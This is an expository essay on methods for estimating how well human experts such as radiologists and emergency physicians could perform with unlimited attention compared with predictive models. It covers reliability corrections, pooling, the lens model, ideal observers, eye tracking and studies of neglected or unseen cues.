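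A confirmed plateau shows that an expert won't improve by spending more time in the same way. The remaining signal may still be visible to her, because a radiologist who looks only for a mass will also stop improving. Finding out why she stopped requires tests of perception, including eye tracking.

### Estimates that are too low or too high

Any score an expert achieves under the permitted conditions is, apart from sampling error, a lower bound on her own benchmark, because she has shown she can reach it. This includes scores at normal working speed, and scores at the longest time allowed if they were still rising.

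Estimates can be too high when they include help that the definition excludes, such as a colleague's opinion or practice cases with known outcomes. Selection can also inflate them. If an investigator tests ten readers at five budgets and reports the highest of the 50 scores, part of that score is luck. She can avoid this by choosing the best budget on half of the cases and scoring it on the other half. An exceptional reader's score is a fair lower bound on what a human can do, but it may be far above what her colleagues would achieve with any amount of time.

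A plateau extrapolated from short budgets can be too high or too low, as the two curves show. An estimate from approximating HCH by dividing a case among several people can also err in either direction, since they may combine their answers well or miss how the parts of the case relate.

Low and high estimates of an expert's score with unlimited attention support different conclusions. If a lower bound already matches the model's score, lack of time or effort is enough to explain the gap, and there is no need to look for a signal that experts can't see. If the model still beats an estimate that is probably too high, more time won't close the remaining gap. If the model's score falls between the two estimates, the investigator can't yet tell whether the remaining gap comes from lack of time, and needs to give readers more time or recruit more of them.

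## Removing inconsistency from expert judgements

Few investigators can pay experts to spend hours on every case, but judgements made at normal speed can still show how well the same experts would do if they never contradicted themselves. Experts often contradict themselves. In *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement*, Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the diagnoses of doctors who had read the same images twice, months apart. Among 102 radiologists who each judged up to 109 mammograms, the typical radiologist reversed her diagnosis on 21% of them. Among 13 physicians who read 300 images of the lower spine, the typical physician reversed 13%.

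Variation in an expert's judgements that has nothing to do with the case is noise, and it makes her seem to get less information from a scan than she does.

### Judging the same cases twice

Suppose an expert rates the risk in each case on a scale, then rates the same cases again some months later. Her reliability is the correlation between her two sets of ratings. For most of this section, her accuracy is the correlation between her ratings and the outcomes.

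Each rating has a stable part, which would come back every time, and some noise. Reliability is the share of the variance in her ratings that comes from the stable part. Noise widens the spread of the ratings without moving them any closer to the outcomes, so removing it gives

accuracy without noise = accuracy / √reliability.

If an expert's ratings have an accuracy of 0.50 and a reliability of 0.50, removing her inconsistency would raise her accuracy to 0.50/√0.50 = 0.71. This would double the share of the outcome's variance that her ratings explain, because that share is the square of the accuracy. If she averaged k readings of each case, her accuracy would be 0.50 × √(k / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.50)).

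| Readings averaged | Accuracy | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.58 | 33% |
| 4 | 0.63 | 40% |
| 8 | 0.67 | 44% |
| No limit | 0.71 | 50% |

The method needs only two readings of each case to estimate the bottom row, but the estimate is rough. With 100 cases, a measured reliability of 0.50 has a 95% interval of about 0.34 to 0.63, which puts the corrected accuracy between 0.63 and 0.86, before allowing for any error in the 0.50 accuracy.

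The correction assumes that the noise in an expert's second reading of a case is unrelated to the noise in her first. If she remembers the case, she will probably repeat her mistake, which makes her look more reliable than she is and the correction too small. A gap of several months makes her less likely to remember, but it also gives her standards time to change. A lasting change counts as noise and makes the correction too large.

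The result also applies to the expert at the pace she worked, and she might notice more if she looked for longer. When the task is mostly searching, as in CAMELYON16, a second reading gives her another chance to find the tumour, so repeating the reading has partly the same effect as giving her more time.

### Yes-or-no answers

A reader can agree with herself on most cases and still have zero reliability. If she flagged a random 10% of scans on each reading, she would contradict herself on only 18% of them, compared with 21% for the typical radiologist in the mammogram study. So we can't infer from the 21% how much accuracy those radiologists lost to inconsistency.

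For yes-or-no answers, the equivalent of averaging is a majority vote among the expert's own readings, which can reduce accuracy. In the model that Litvinova and colleagues use, an expert who has a probability P of getting a case right contradicts herself between two readings with probability 2P(1 − P). This is 42% whether P is 0.7 or 0.3, but the majority of five readings would be right 84% of the time at P = 0.7 and only 16% of the time at P = 0.3.

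Litvinova and colleagues call a case wicked if the evidence tends to point experts to the wrong answer, and both their datasets contained a considerable number of wicked cases. Suppose P is 0.3 for the fifth of cases that are wicked and 0.7 for the rest. An expert who read each case once would be right 62% of the time. Endless rereading would raise that to only 80%, because the expert would get every wicked case wrong.

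In the mammogram data, individual radiologists were most consistent on the cases where their colleagues agreed, whether they were right or wrong. An expert's consistency on a case is therefore poor evidence that the expert is right.

### Averaging several experts

Getting one reading from each of five radiologists is usually easier than getting five from the same radiologist. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (Wolf, Krause and colleagues, 2015) combined independent readings of mammograms by majority vote and similar rules. The combined readings detected more cancers than single radiologists did, with fewer false alarms. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians vs Individual Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) pooled physicians' ranked lists of possible diagnoses for written cases. Groups as small as two were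 more accurate than individual physicians, and accuracy kept rising up to groups of nine.

A group can beat its average member more easily than its best one. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2016), in *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments*, found that similar accuracy among doctors was a key condition for a group to beat its best member. They studied more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by more than 140 doctors, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Diagnoses*. When the doctors' accuracies differed too much, the group did worse than its best member.

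Averaging two experts' ratings can be more or less accurate than using the better expert's alone, depending on how accurate the other expert is. Suppose their ratings correlate at 0.3. If their accuracies are 0.6 and 0.5, the average has an accuracy of 0.68. If their accuracies are 0.6 and 0.2, the average has an accuracy of 0.50, which is worse than the better expert's alone.

A more basic problem with using pooling to measure noise is that it removes more than noise. Suppose each expert has an accuracy of 0.50 and a reliability of 0.50, but different experts' ratings correlate at only 0.35. Averaging unlimited readings by one expert gives 0.71, as before, while averaging unlimited experts gives 0.50/√0.35 = 0.85. The additional 0.14 comes from stable differences between people, so no expert could gain it just by becoming consistent. For example, one radiologist may always overweight a cue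 that another always neglects, or know a sign that the others never learned.

Pooling also blends the experts' thresholds. In *Pooling decisions decreases variation in response bias and accuracy*, Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues report that pooling five experts' decisions cut the variation in sensitivity between decision makers by 52% for breast cancer, 54% for skin cancer and 41% for fingerprints. This benefits patients, because their diagnosis depends less on who is on duty. To measure how much of the improvement comes from removing noise, an investigator needs some of the experts to read some of the cases twice.

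### The lens model

Another way to make an expert consistent is to work out what rule she seems to follow and let a formula apply it. This approach comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, whose lens model treats the judgement and the outcome as two separate functions of the same cues. The researcher fits one linear formula that predicts the outcome from the cues and another that predicts the expert's judgement from them. The lens model equation then splits her accuracy, r, into parts:

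r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

- **Re** is the correlation between the outcome and the formula fitted to it. No linear use of these cues can do better.
- **Rs** is the correlation between the expert's judgements and the formula fitted to them, so it shows how closely she follows a linear rule.
- **G** is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, which shows how well her weights match the best ones.
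- **C** is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if she combines cues in some valid way that a weighted sum can't express, or uses something predictive that isn't on the list of cues.

With G = 0.9, Re = 0.8, Rs = 0.7 and C = 0, her accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504. If she applied her own weights with perfect consistency, Rs would be 1 and her accuracy would be G·Re = 0.72. The ceiling is 0.80, so she falls short by 0.296. Inconsistency would account for 0.216 of that shortfall, and poor weights for the other 0.08.

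Rs falls when an expert's judgements are noisy, but it also falls when she has fixed habits that a linear formula can't reproduce, such as ignoring a blood test until it passes some cutoff. If her reliability is 0.49, which is Rs squared, the repetition method gives 0.504/√0.49 = 0.72, the same as the lens model. If her reliability is 0.80, repetition gives only 0.56, and the difference of 0.16 would come from overriding habits she applies every time. A few repeated cases are therefore worth including even in a study that relies on the lens model.

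### Twenty-nine psychologists and their formulas

In *Man versus model of man*, Goldberg (1970) tested whether a formula fitted to an expert's judgements, without outcome data, could be more accurate than the expert. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated 861 patients on a scale from neurotic to psychotic, using only each patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire, the MMPI. The table also shows a pooled judge, which is the average of all 29 ratings of each patient.

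| | Typical psychologist | Pooled judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (r) | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Accuracy of the fitted formula (G·Re) | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Match of weights (G) | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Consistency with a linear rule (Rs) | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Unexplained part (C) | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Ceiling (Re) | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The formulas beat 25 of the 29 psychologists they were fitted to. Formulas fitted using about 86 patients still won 72% of the comparisons on the other 775, so the advantage didn't come only from fitting and scoring on the same patients.

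However, replacing the typical psychologist's judgements with her formula's predictions raised accuracy by only 0.03, a sixth of the gap between her accuracy and the ceiling. Most of that gap came from the weights she gave the scores, which working more carefully would not have changed.

Pooling reached an accuracy of 0.35, better than the formulas. The table shows that noise removal wasn't the only reason, since the pooled judge also had better weights and a higher C. By the pooling formula, adding any number of similar psychologists would have raised accuracy by less than another 0.01. The best single psychologist, at 0.39, still beat the pooled judge. Kurvers and colleagues' result about unequal groups would predict this, since individual accuracies ranged from 0.14 to 0.39.

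### Random weights

Dawes (1979) argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that the formula's success does not establish that the psychologists had sound rules and applied them erratically. He and a colleague, Corrigan, built 10,000 formulas whose cue weights had the right sign but a random size, and compared them with the formulas fitted to judges.

| What the judges predicted | Judge | Judge's formula | Random weights | Equal weights | Best weights |
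|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades, judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| The same grades, judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Professors' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

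On average, random weights did about as well as the judges' own, and equal weights beat the judges' formulas every time. So the accuracy of a judge's formula may reflect only her knowledge of which cues matter and in which direction, and a beginner could learn that from a one-page list. Estimates of an expert's knowledge that use G·Re should therefore include the equal-weights score for comparison.

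A weighted sum changes little when its weights change. If two cues are uncorrelated, a formula that gives the first twice the weight of the second correlates at 0.80 with a formula with those weights reversed. Even a judge with a G as high as 0.80 could therefore have the importance of the two cues backwards.

The form in which cues enter the formula can matter more than their weights. In a study by Libby, 43 loan officers predicted which firms would go bankrupt, and 77% of them beat the formulas fitted to their own judgements. Several of the financial ratios used as cues had very lopsided distributions. When Goldberg rescaled them and refitted the formulas to the same judgements, 72% of the formulas beat the officers.

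Dawes's explanation for all this is that experts are good at choosing and coding information but bad at combining it. He cites a study by Einhorn in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw, and then rated the overall severity. The ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula using the doctors' own coded observations did predict survival, so the doctors had seen the relevant signs. Correcting for noise only scales up an existing correlation, so it could not have rescued the overall ratings.

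### Fifty years of lens model studies

Goldberg studied a single task, and one with a low ceiling. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected results from 78 papers covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgements. (The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 tasks.)

| Average over the 259 tasks | |
|---|---|
| Judges' accuracy | 0.55 |
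| Accuracy of the judges' formulas (G·Re) | 0.64 |
| Ceiling (Re) | 0.79 |
| Match of weights (G) | 0.81 |
| Consistency (Rs) | 0.80 |
| Unexplained part (C) | 0.05 |

On these averages, making the judges perfectly consistent would close 0.09 of the 0.24 gap between them and the ceiling, or a little over a third. Most of the remaining gap comes from the weights the judges give the inputs.

That third may not carry over to medicine. Most of the tasks were laboratory exercises with two or three cues, and judges' weights matched the right ones much less closely when there were more than three (a G of 0.71 against 0.88). After adjusting for differences between the tasks, Karelaia and Hogarth found experts more consistent than novices but no better at weighting the cues, so removing inconsistency may improve a radiologist's judgements less than a student's. They also warn that a fitted formula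 can be properly tested only on new cases. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* criticises earlier reviews of this literature for not correcting for measurement error, which can make both judges and formulas look less accurate than they are.

### The ideal observer

Perception researchers often make their own images, so they can calculate the best performance that anyone could achieve. An ideal observer is a procedure that knows exactly how the images were made and uses all the information in them. Researchers compare it with people using d′, the distance between the averages of two bell curves, one for each kind of image, measured in standard deviations. (They call d′ sensitivity, but it isn't the share of cancers caught.) A person's efficiency is

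efficiency = (d′ of the person / d′ of the ideal observer)².

A person with a d′ of 1 has an AUC of 0.76, and an ideal observer with a d′ of 2 has an AUC of 0.92. The person's efficiency is the square of the ratio of these d′ values, or 25%. The ratio is squared because d′ grows with the square root of the number of independent pieces of evidence, so the ideal observer could match the person's performance with a quarter of the evidence she was shown.

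*Optimal speed estimation in natural image movies predicts human performance* measured the efficiency of three people judging how fast short films were moving. Worsening the ideal observer by a single amount for each person reproduced that person's results in every condition. But efficiency alone doesn't show whether a person's low score comes from noise in their head or from poor use of the image.

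Repeating images lets researchers measure how inconsistent a person's judgements are. *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations* describes blocks of 50 trials in which the last 25 repeat the images from the first 25 in a new order. Researchers can estimate the person's internal noise, k, from the share of correct answers and the share of repeated images that get the same answer twice. k is the spread in the person's impressions caused by noise, divided by the spread caused by differences between the images.

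Removing the noise multiplies d′ by √(1 + k²). If k = 1, the example person's d′ rises from 1 to 1.41 and her efficiency from 25% to 50%. She loses the remaining 50% by using the image badly. This is the reliability correction in different units, since k = 1 means that half the variance in her impressions of similar images is noise.

The method can also identify people who are systematically wrong. Someone who guesses gives the same answer to a repeated image half the time. Someone with k = 1 who is also right only half the time, and who says yes and no equally often, repeats her answer about 67% of the time, because she is responding to something in the image that has no bearing on the correct answer. Having her reread the images more times won't improve her accuracy.

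People seem to use images in much the same way in basic visual tasks. According to *How distinct sources of nuisance variability in natural images and scenes limit human stereopsis*, Chin and Burge found that differences in people's efficiency at judging speed came almost entirely from internal noise. But radiologists have had less practice at reading CT scans than people have had at judging speed, so they may well differ more in what they look for.

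These calculations usually assume that the noise follows a bell curve. *Facial feature representations in visual working memory* makes the same assumption and extends the method to rating scales, which suit the kind of test that gets the most information from an expert.

The ideal observer cannot be computed for medical images, because nobody knows all the statistics of a CT scan. Vision researcher Miguel Eckstein, quoted in *AI learns to pay covert attention* (Fernandez, 2024), says that it works only for simple laboratory tasks. His group trained a neural network on such tasks, and it performed comparably to the ideal observer, which suggests using a network as a substitute. With scans, however, nobody can check how close the network comes to the ideal. A radiologist's efficiency relative to a model is therefore an upper limit on her true efficiency, and it exceeds 100% if she outperforms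 the model. Her internal noise is easier to measure, because it only requires showing her the same scans twice.

### Shared errors and unlisted cues

If all radiologists wrongly learned in training that a certain texture is harmless, they will ignore it on every reading. Their reliability will be high and they will agree with each other, but a formula fitted to their judgements will also give the texture no weight. Goldberg quotes Cronbach and Gleser's warning that a formula fitted to several judges reproduces any misconceptions they share.

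Shared errors also limit how much pooling can improve accuracy. When experts with an accuracy of 0.50 correlate at 0.80 with one another instead of 0.35, pooling any number of them raises accuracy to at most 0.56. Science of Intelligence's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of text-based cases in which adding a single AI model to a group of human diagnosticians substantially improved the results, because people and AI made different kinds of error. Mixed groups may work well in a clinic, but their scores would not measure what people alone can extract from the inputs.

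Another weakness of the lens model is that somebody must list the cues and give each one a value, which is easy for 11 questionnaire scores but very hard for a scan. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, C averaged 0.03 when researchers gave judges the cue values and 0.13 when judges had to work them out, probably because the judges were using information the researchers hadn't listed. A formula fitted to those judgements leaves out that information, which may be the most expert part of the judgement.

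Asking experts to code what they see, as Einhorn did, captures only the features they can name. A radiologist who half-notices an odd texture in a pancreas may have no word for it. Repeated readings don't require a list of cues, so they are the better choice for images. If a radiologist's score is still below the model's after correcting for inconsistency, she is making some of the same mistakes every time, but we can't tell from her ratings alone whether she misjudges the texture or doesn't see it.

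## Finding the cause of the remaining gap

To find out why a radiologist still performs worse than the model, an investigator needs to know where the radiologist looked, which signs she can report, and whether she can tell apart two scans that differ in only one sign.

### Where the expert looked

An eye tracker records the direction of a person's gaze many times a second. The eyes jump from point to point and take in information only during the rests between jumps, called fixations. Vision is sharp only within an area about 1.5 degrees across, a little less than the width of a thumb at arm's length. An investigator who knows where a tumour is can therefore check whether it ever fell inside that area, and for how long.

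In 1978, Kundel, Nodine and Carmody used gaze records to classify the lung nodules (small round growths) that radiologists had missed on chest X-rays.

| What the radiologist's eyes did | Share of misses | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Never fixated the nodule | About 30% | Search |
| Fixated it briefly | About 25% | Recognition |
| Fixated it for a long time, but she reported nothing | About 45% | Decision |

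The radiologist had therefore looked directly at the nodule in about seven out of ten misses. The shares are only a rough guide, because the study was small and covered one kind of abnormality, and because researchers have to choose the cutoff between brief and long fixations.

Later work often groups the first two rows as perceptual errors. Vutukuri, Awasthi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Read*, cite an estimate that such errors make up 60–80% of radiologists' mistakes of interpretation. They define a perceptual error as one where the radiologist knows enough to make the diagnosis but doesn't see the abnormality. If such errors explained most of the gap between radiologists and a model, radiologists would need better search habits rather than new knowledge. But such counts mostly cover abnormalities that another radiologist recognised later. They leave out any cue that only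 a model has found, so they can't show how much of a model's lead comes from such cues.

Eye tracking also works best for signs that occupy a particular spot. A radiologist checking for pancreatic cancer will look at the pancreas. If the sign is a slight change in texture throughout the organ, a long fixation doesn't show whether she noticed the change and dismissed it or never noticed it.

More looking sometimes accompanies more mistakes. Anikina, Ibragimova and colleagues, in *Longitudinal anatomical attention maps for recognizing diagnostic errors from radiologists’ eye movements*, tracked four radiologists as each read 1,000 chest X-rays. Readings in which the eyes switched often between the two lungs had about 2.5 times the odds of being wrong. Correct readings tended to have fewer fixations, spread more efficiently over the chest. Difficult X-rays probably cause both the extra looking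 and the errors, so looking less wouldn't necessarily make a radiologist more accurate.

Statistics about the radiologist's gaze predicted which readings were wrong with an AUC of 0.69. A neural network that also received the parts of the image the radiologist had looked at reached 0.79. These predictions could help decide which readings to check again, but they don't identify the cause of an error, because the researchers counted a missed abnormality as the same kind of mistake whether the radiologist never saw it or saw it and rejected it.

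### Pointing to the spot

A cheaper test needs no eye tracker. The investigator marks the abnormality's location on the scan, without saying what it might be, and asks the radiologist to judge again. If she now recognises the abnormality, her earlier difficulty was in finding it.

The mark is a hint, so the investigator also has to mark healthy spots on other scans. Suppose a radiologist calls cancer at 60 of 100 marked tumours that she had previously missed, and at 10 of 100 marked healthy spots. If she is as likely to guess cancer at a tumour she doesn't recognise as at a healthy spot, she recognised about 56 of the tumours and guessed the other 4. The investigator should choose which spots to mark using the confirmed outcomes, because marks based on the model's predictions would reveal its output to her.

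Vutukuri and colleagues built a tool, RADAR, that does something similar in routine work. It compares a radiologist's finished annotations with a model's and highlights regions that only the model marked, without naming a disease. To test it, they simulated misses by deleting one annotation at random from about 30% of the abnormal X-rays. RADAR found 78% of the deleted abnormalities, and 44% of its highlights were correct. Because the deletions were random, the deleted abnormalities were as conspicuous as the ones that remained. Real misses are likely to be fainter, and so harder to detect for both the tool and a radiologist taking a second look.

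### Skill or threshold

A radiologist may look at a nodule for a long time and still not report it, either because she can't tell that it is dangerous or because she wants stronger evidence before she raises an alarm. Probability ratings can separate these explanations in a reader study. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2019) shows how to separate them using ordinary hospital records.

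One study examined pneumonia diagnoses based on 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration. Radiologists on duty at the same place and time received cases almost at random, so their patients should have had pneumonia equally often. For each radiologist, the researchers calculated the share of patients she diagnosed with pneumonia and the share who left with undiagnosed pneumonia. They identified the missed cases from diagnoses over the next few days.

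In this invented example, two radiologists each have 1,000 patients. The last two rows assume that 60 patients in each group have pneumonia.

| | Radiologist A | Radiologist B |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed with pneumonia | 90 | 120 |
| Left with undiagnosed pneumonia | 10 | 20 |
| Correct diagnoses | 50 | 40 |
| False alarms | 40 | 80 |

A finds 10 more cases than B and raises 40 fewer false alarms. Those differences would be the same whether 50 or 80 patients had pneumonia, so the investigator doesn't need to know the true number. As in the PANDA study of pancreas scans, a different threshold can't explain why A does better on both measures, so B must be getting less information about her patients.

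Radiologists who diagnosed more patients also tended to miss more cases, according to *The role of diagnostic skill*, Microeconomic Insights' summary of the research. The researchers' explanation is that radiologists consider a miss about 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm, so the less skilled ones diagnose more people to avoid misses. In their model, giving all radiologists the same skill would reduce the variation in diagnosis rates by 39% and in miss rates by 78%. Having them all weigh misses against false alarms in the same way would reduce the variation in diagnosis rates by 29% and have no significant effect on miss rates.

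Differences in skill among radiologists can help explain why a model outperforms them. The researchers estimated that the correlation between a radiologist's impression of a case and the truth was 0.76 at the 10th percentile of skill and 0.93 at the 90th. A limit of human vision probably doesn't explain the lower figure, because more skilled radiologists get much more from the same kind of X-ray. Similarly, if the best radiologists in a study match the model on new cases, the model could outperform the average radiologist without using a signal that people can't see.

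Skill here means everything except the threshold, including effort and help from colleagues. The more skilled radiologists spent longer on their reports, so the extra time may explain some of the difference. The correlations depend on assumptions about the form of radiologists' impressions, but the comparison of A with B does not.

### Known cues, badly combined

If experts know all the relevant cues but weigh them badly, an algorithm given only those cues should predict almost as well as a model given the whole input. If the algorithm predicts much worse, the model must be using information that isn't among the experts' cues.

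Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan (2017), in *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?*, used this reasoning to test psychological theories instead of experts. They asked people online to make up sequences of eight coin flips that looked random, and kept 21,975 of them. People switch between heads and tails too often in such sequences and avoid long runs. One task was to predict the eighth flip from the first seven, and another was to tell a person's sequence from a real coin's.

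There are only 128 possible sequences of seven flips, so the researchers could estimate the best achievable prediction by looking up what people usually did next after each one. They then calculated each rule's completeness, which is the share of the achievable improvement over guessing that the rule delivers:

completeness = (error of guessing − error of the rule) / (error of guessing − lowest achievable error).

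The errors are Brier scores, so completeness is the rule's predictive value as a share of the maximum. For predicting the next flip, the error is 0.2500 for guessing, 0.2492 for the best published theory and 0.2439 for the lookup table. The theory therefore reduces the error by 0.0008, compared with 0.0061 for the table, which makes its completeness 13%.

| Prediction rule | Next flip | Person or coin |
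|---|---|---|
| Best published theory | 13% | 15% |
| Decision tree using known features, two parameters | 38% | 53% |
| Decision tree using arbitrary patterns, two parameters | 20% | 10% |
| Decision tree using known features, no limit | 93% | 81% |
| Lookup table | 100% | 100% |

The known features came from earlier research and included the number of heads and the lengths of runs. A decision tree, which predicts by applying a series of tests to the features, achieved most of the possible improvement with them. The researchers concluded that the theories used roughly the right features and failed mainly because they combined them badly.

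The 93% is weaker evidence than it looks. With 55 features and combinations of features to describe 128 sequences, an unrestricted tree can come close to rebuilding the lookup table, even if the features have no special psychological importance. The two-parameter trees provide better evidence, since they are too simple to do that, and they still did much better with known features than with arbitrary patterns. (The known features had some advantage even there, because they could take many values, while each pattern was only present or absent.)

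To apply the method to experts, an investigator would ask them to record every cue they consider relevant in each case, then train an algorithm on those records and the outcomes. Suppose that on new cases the experts' judgements have a predictive value of 0.020, the algorithm's predictions 0.035 and the model's 0.040. Better use of the recorded cues would then close 0.015 of the 0.020 gap, or 75%. The other 0.005 may come from cues the experts left out, or from recording the others carelessly.

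The studies already described found different causes for the gap. The doctors who examined biopsies for Hodgkin's disease recorded the right signs but combined them badly, while the list of signs recorded for the knee X-rays seems to have been incomplete.

### Which cues physicians neglect

In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2019), Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked for the cues that emergency physicians neglect or overrate when deciding whom to test for a blocked coronary artery, the usual cause of a heart attack. They used records of 246,265 visits to one hospital. Test results are missing for untested patients, just as outcomes are missing for jailed defendants, so the researchers checked whether those patients later had heart problems or died.

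Physicians tested many patients who were predictably at low risk and did not test many who were predictably at high risk. To find out why, the researchers fitted a series of linear formulas that predicted test results, each using a fixed number of variables from patients' records. The formula that best predicted the results of new tests used 224 variables, while the one that best matched physicians' decisions about whom to test used 49. The additional information in the larger formula helped predict test results but was unrelated to whom the physicians tested.

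Physicians gave roughly appropriate weight to most of the 49 variables, but too much to chest pain. Although chest pain does indicate a higher risk, patients who reported it were 16 percentage points more likely to get a test than patients with the same predicted risk who didn't. In general, physicians gave too much weight to typical heart attack symptoms and too little to earlier laboratory results and vital signs such as blood pressure.

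Neglected variables seemed especially important for the high-risk patients who went untested. The researchers ranked patients by how far the 49-variable formula underestimated their risk compared with the full model, and 74% of the untested high-risk patients were in the most underestimated fifth. Part of this result is automatic, because selecting patients with high predicted risk in the full model tends to pick out people for whom a simpler formula gives a lower estimate. Overrated symptoms also account for many of the same patients, so the error can't be split into separate shares for the two explanations.

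The physicians had information that the main model lacked, including the electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. In a subset of patients, adding the electrocardiogram lowered the predicted risk for 97.5% of them. Other evidence from the study makes it unlikely that the physicians' extra information explains the whole gap. Physicians varied in how readily they tested, so a patient's chance of a test depended partly on who was on duty. Among the highest-risk patients, those who arrived during shifts with the highest testing rates were about a third less likely to die within a year than those who arrived during shifts with the lowest.

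Changing the physicians' threshold for testing wouldn't solve the problem, because physicians who tested less cut useful and useless tests by similar proportions. Between the shifts with the most testing and those with the least, the share of patients tested fell from 3.0% to 0.4% in the lowest-risk group and from 32.3% to 5.8% in the highest-risk group.

The study doesn't show whether physicians would use the other 175 variables if they had more time. Emergency departments are busy, and reading old laboratory results takes longer than hearing a patient complain of chest pain. Physicians may learn from experience. With each additional year of it, those in the study tested the highest-risk patients 0.58 percentage points more often and the lowest-risk patients slightly less often. Grove and Meehl's older review found almost no benefit from experience. The newer result is a correlation at one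 hospital, and experienced physicians may differ from new ones in other ways.

### Cues without a name

An investigator can look for cues that experts have never put into words by altering images so that the model's prediction changes, then asking people what else has changed in the images. Asking experts to list their cues can't reveal such cues.

In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) trained an algorithm to predict from a defendant's mug shot alone whether a judge would jail the defendant before trial. The algorithm was trained on judges' decisions, so its predictions don't measure whether a defendant was dangerous. The face accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation in those decisions. Judges jailed the quarter of defendants with the highest predictions 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter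 with the lowest. The difference in jailing rates between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes was only 4.8 points.

The researchers then worked out what the algorithm was using:

1. They checked the known explanations. Age, gender, race, skin colour and traits from earlier psychology research, such as how trustworthy a face looks, together explained 22.3% of the variation in the algorithm's predictions.
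2. They paid people to guess from the photographs whom judges would jail. Such guesses can reflect knowledge that people can't put into words. People did slightly better than chance, and the algorithm's predictions remained informative after the researchers accounted for the guesses.
3. They altered each photograph to produce a pair of artificial faces, as similar as possible except that the algorithm gave one a higher chance of jail.
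4. They asked new participants to pick the higher-risk face in each pair, and told them whether they were right. Accuracy began only modestly above 50% and rose quickly to nearly 70%.
5. They asked the participants to describe the difference. According to Bocconi University, over 30% said that one face looked better groomed.
6. Other people rated the original mug shots for grooming, and their ratings correlated with the algorithm's predictions.
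7. The researchers made new pairs that did not differ in grooming. This time participants noticed that one face was wider or heavier.

Judges were less likely to jail defendants who looked well groomed or heavy-faced. Detention rates differed by 5.5 percentage points between the top and bottom quarters for grooming, and by 7 for heaviness. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society hadn't known about either pattern. The two features explained far more of the algorithm's predictions than race, skin colour or any other known factor except gender. Grooming alone explained only a fraction of them, and the researchers thought there were more features to find.

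It was important that the participants knew nothing about the theory, because researchers who study altered faces themselves may see whatever they expect to see. Independent raters provide a further check, because a description is useful only if other people can apply it to real photographs and produce ratings that track the model's predictions.

An investigator could apply the same procedure to a model like REDMOD by altering pancreas scans to raise or lower the predicted risk of cancer, then asking radiologists what had changed. However, the program that alters the scans may leave traces that radiologists could learn to spot. It may also exaggerate a sign that is much fainter in patients. The nearly 70% accuracy was on artificial pairs and doesn't show how well anyone would do with ordinary mug shots. Radiologists would therefore also need to be tested on unaltered scans.

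### Signals that people may be unable to see

Radiologists may be able to see a difference between altered scans even if they can't describe it. A forced choice can test this by showing a radiologist two scans that differ only in the sign and asking her to pick the dangerous one. She first needs practice in which she is told the correct answers, because otherwise she could see the difference without knowing which version is dangerous.

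The strength of the sign also matters. Suppose that when the investigator exaggerates the sign fourfold, the radiologist picks correctly 76% of the time (a d′ of 1). If her d′ is proportional to the strength of the sign, it would be 0.25 at natural strength, and she would be right 57% of the time. With 50 pairs, the investigator would probably mistake that for guessing, and would need about 400 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even if the radiologist can see the sign at natural strength, it would be of little practical use to her unless an image filter made it stronger.

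Medical images may contain a signal of race that people can't see. In 2022, Gichoya and colleagues trained neural networks to identify patients' self-reported race from medical images. On X-rays, including some from hospitals that had not supplied training data, the AUC ranged from 0.91 to 0.99. Obvious explanations such as body mass index or breast density predicted race much less well. The networks still worked after the researchers filtered the X-rays so heavily that a person couldn't recognise them as X-rays.

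The filtered images look blank to people, who can't see the usual anatomical signs in them, so the networks clearly extract something from these images that people can't. Radiologists may still be able to learn to identify race from the original X-rays. They have no reason to learn this, so the fact that they don't know how is weak evidence that they couldn't. A proper test would teach them with labelled examples, then ask them to identify race in new X-rays.

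Ilyas and colleagues argued more generally in 2019 that image classifiers rely partly on patterns that predict the right label but mean nothing to people. To test this, they made tiny changes to photographs so that a classifier would mislabel a dog as a cat, for example, while a person still saw a dog. They gave each altered photograph the classifier's mistaken label and trained a new classifier on the result. To a person, almost all the labels looked wrong. Yet the new classifier correctly identified about 63% of unaltered photographs, compared with 10% for random guessing among the ten categories. The changes that made the first classifier label dogs as cats must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats.

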